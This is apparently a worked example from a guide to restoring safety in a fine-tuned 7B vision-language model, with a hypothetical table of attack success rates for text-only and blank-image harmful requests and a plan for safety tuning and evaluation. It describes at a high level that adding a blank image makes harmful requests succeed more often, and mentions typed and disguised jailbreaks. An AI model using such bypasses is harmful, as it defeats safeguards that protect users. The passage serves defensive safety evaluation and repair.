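Suppose a team has trained a 7B model on 600,000 items. Reviewers confirm 50 harmful items and find none in a sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations. The team runs the two-by-two experiment on plain harmful requests:

| Model | Text only (ASR) | With a blank image (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 8% | – |
| Trained on filtered data | 35% | 58% |
| Trained on unfiltered data | 38% | 61% |

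Harmful examples account for about 3 points, forgetting for up to 27, and the blank image for 23. A stricter filter could recover at most the part of the 27 points that comes from missed harmful examples, and the sample suggests there are few of these. Freezing layers would require another full training run, and in Lee and colleagues' test it recovered only about a third of the loss on typed requests.

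The team already has a model trained on filtered data, so it should keep that model and tune it on safety data. At the speeds reported for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, this takes under two A100-hours, compared with about 160 for a new training run. A reasonable mixture is VLGuard's 3,000 pairs, 5,000 ordinary items and a few hundred typed jailbreaks with refusals. The team should also add harmless questions that sound dangerous, with proper answers, and balance the opening words.

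The team should set its limits before looking at any results. It might require an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 10% on typed requests, requests with blank images and paraphrased requests. It might also require that the model make no more false refusals than the base model and lose no more than two points on image questions. The remedy may not meet these limits, since Gulati and Raval's Gemma model recovered only partly after training on safe data.

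The next step depends on which limit the model misses. If it refuses too many harmless requests, the team can average its weights with those of the model before safety tuning, trying several values of the mixing weight α on prompts that aren't in the final test. If disguised harmful requests still succeed, more training examples that refuse plain ones are unlikely to help, and the team should add varied jailbreaks or preference pairs. If only image accuracy has dropped, the team should read the answers before retraining, because the scorer may be rejecting correct answers over their format.
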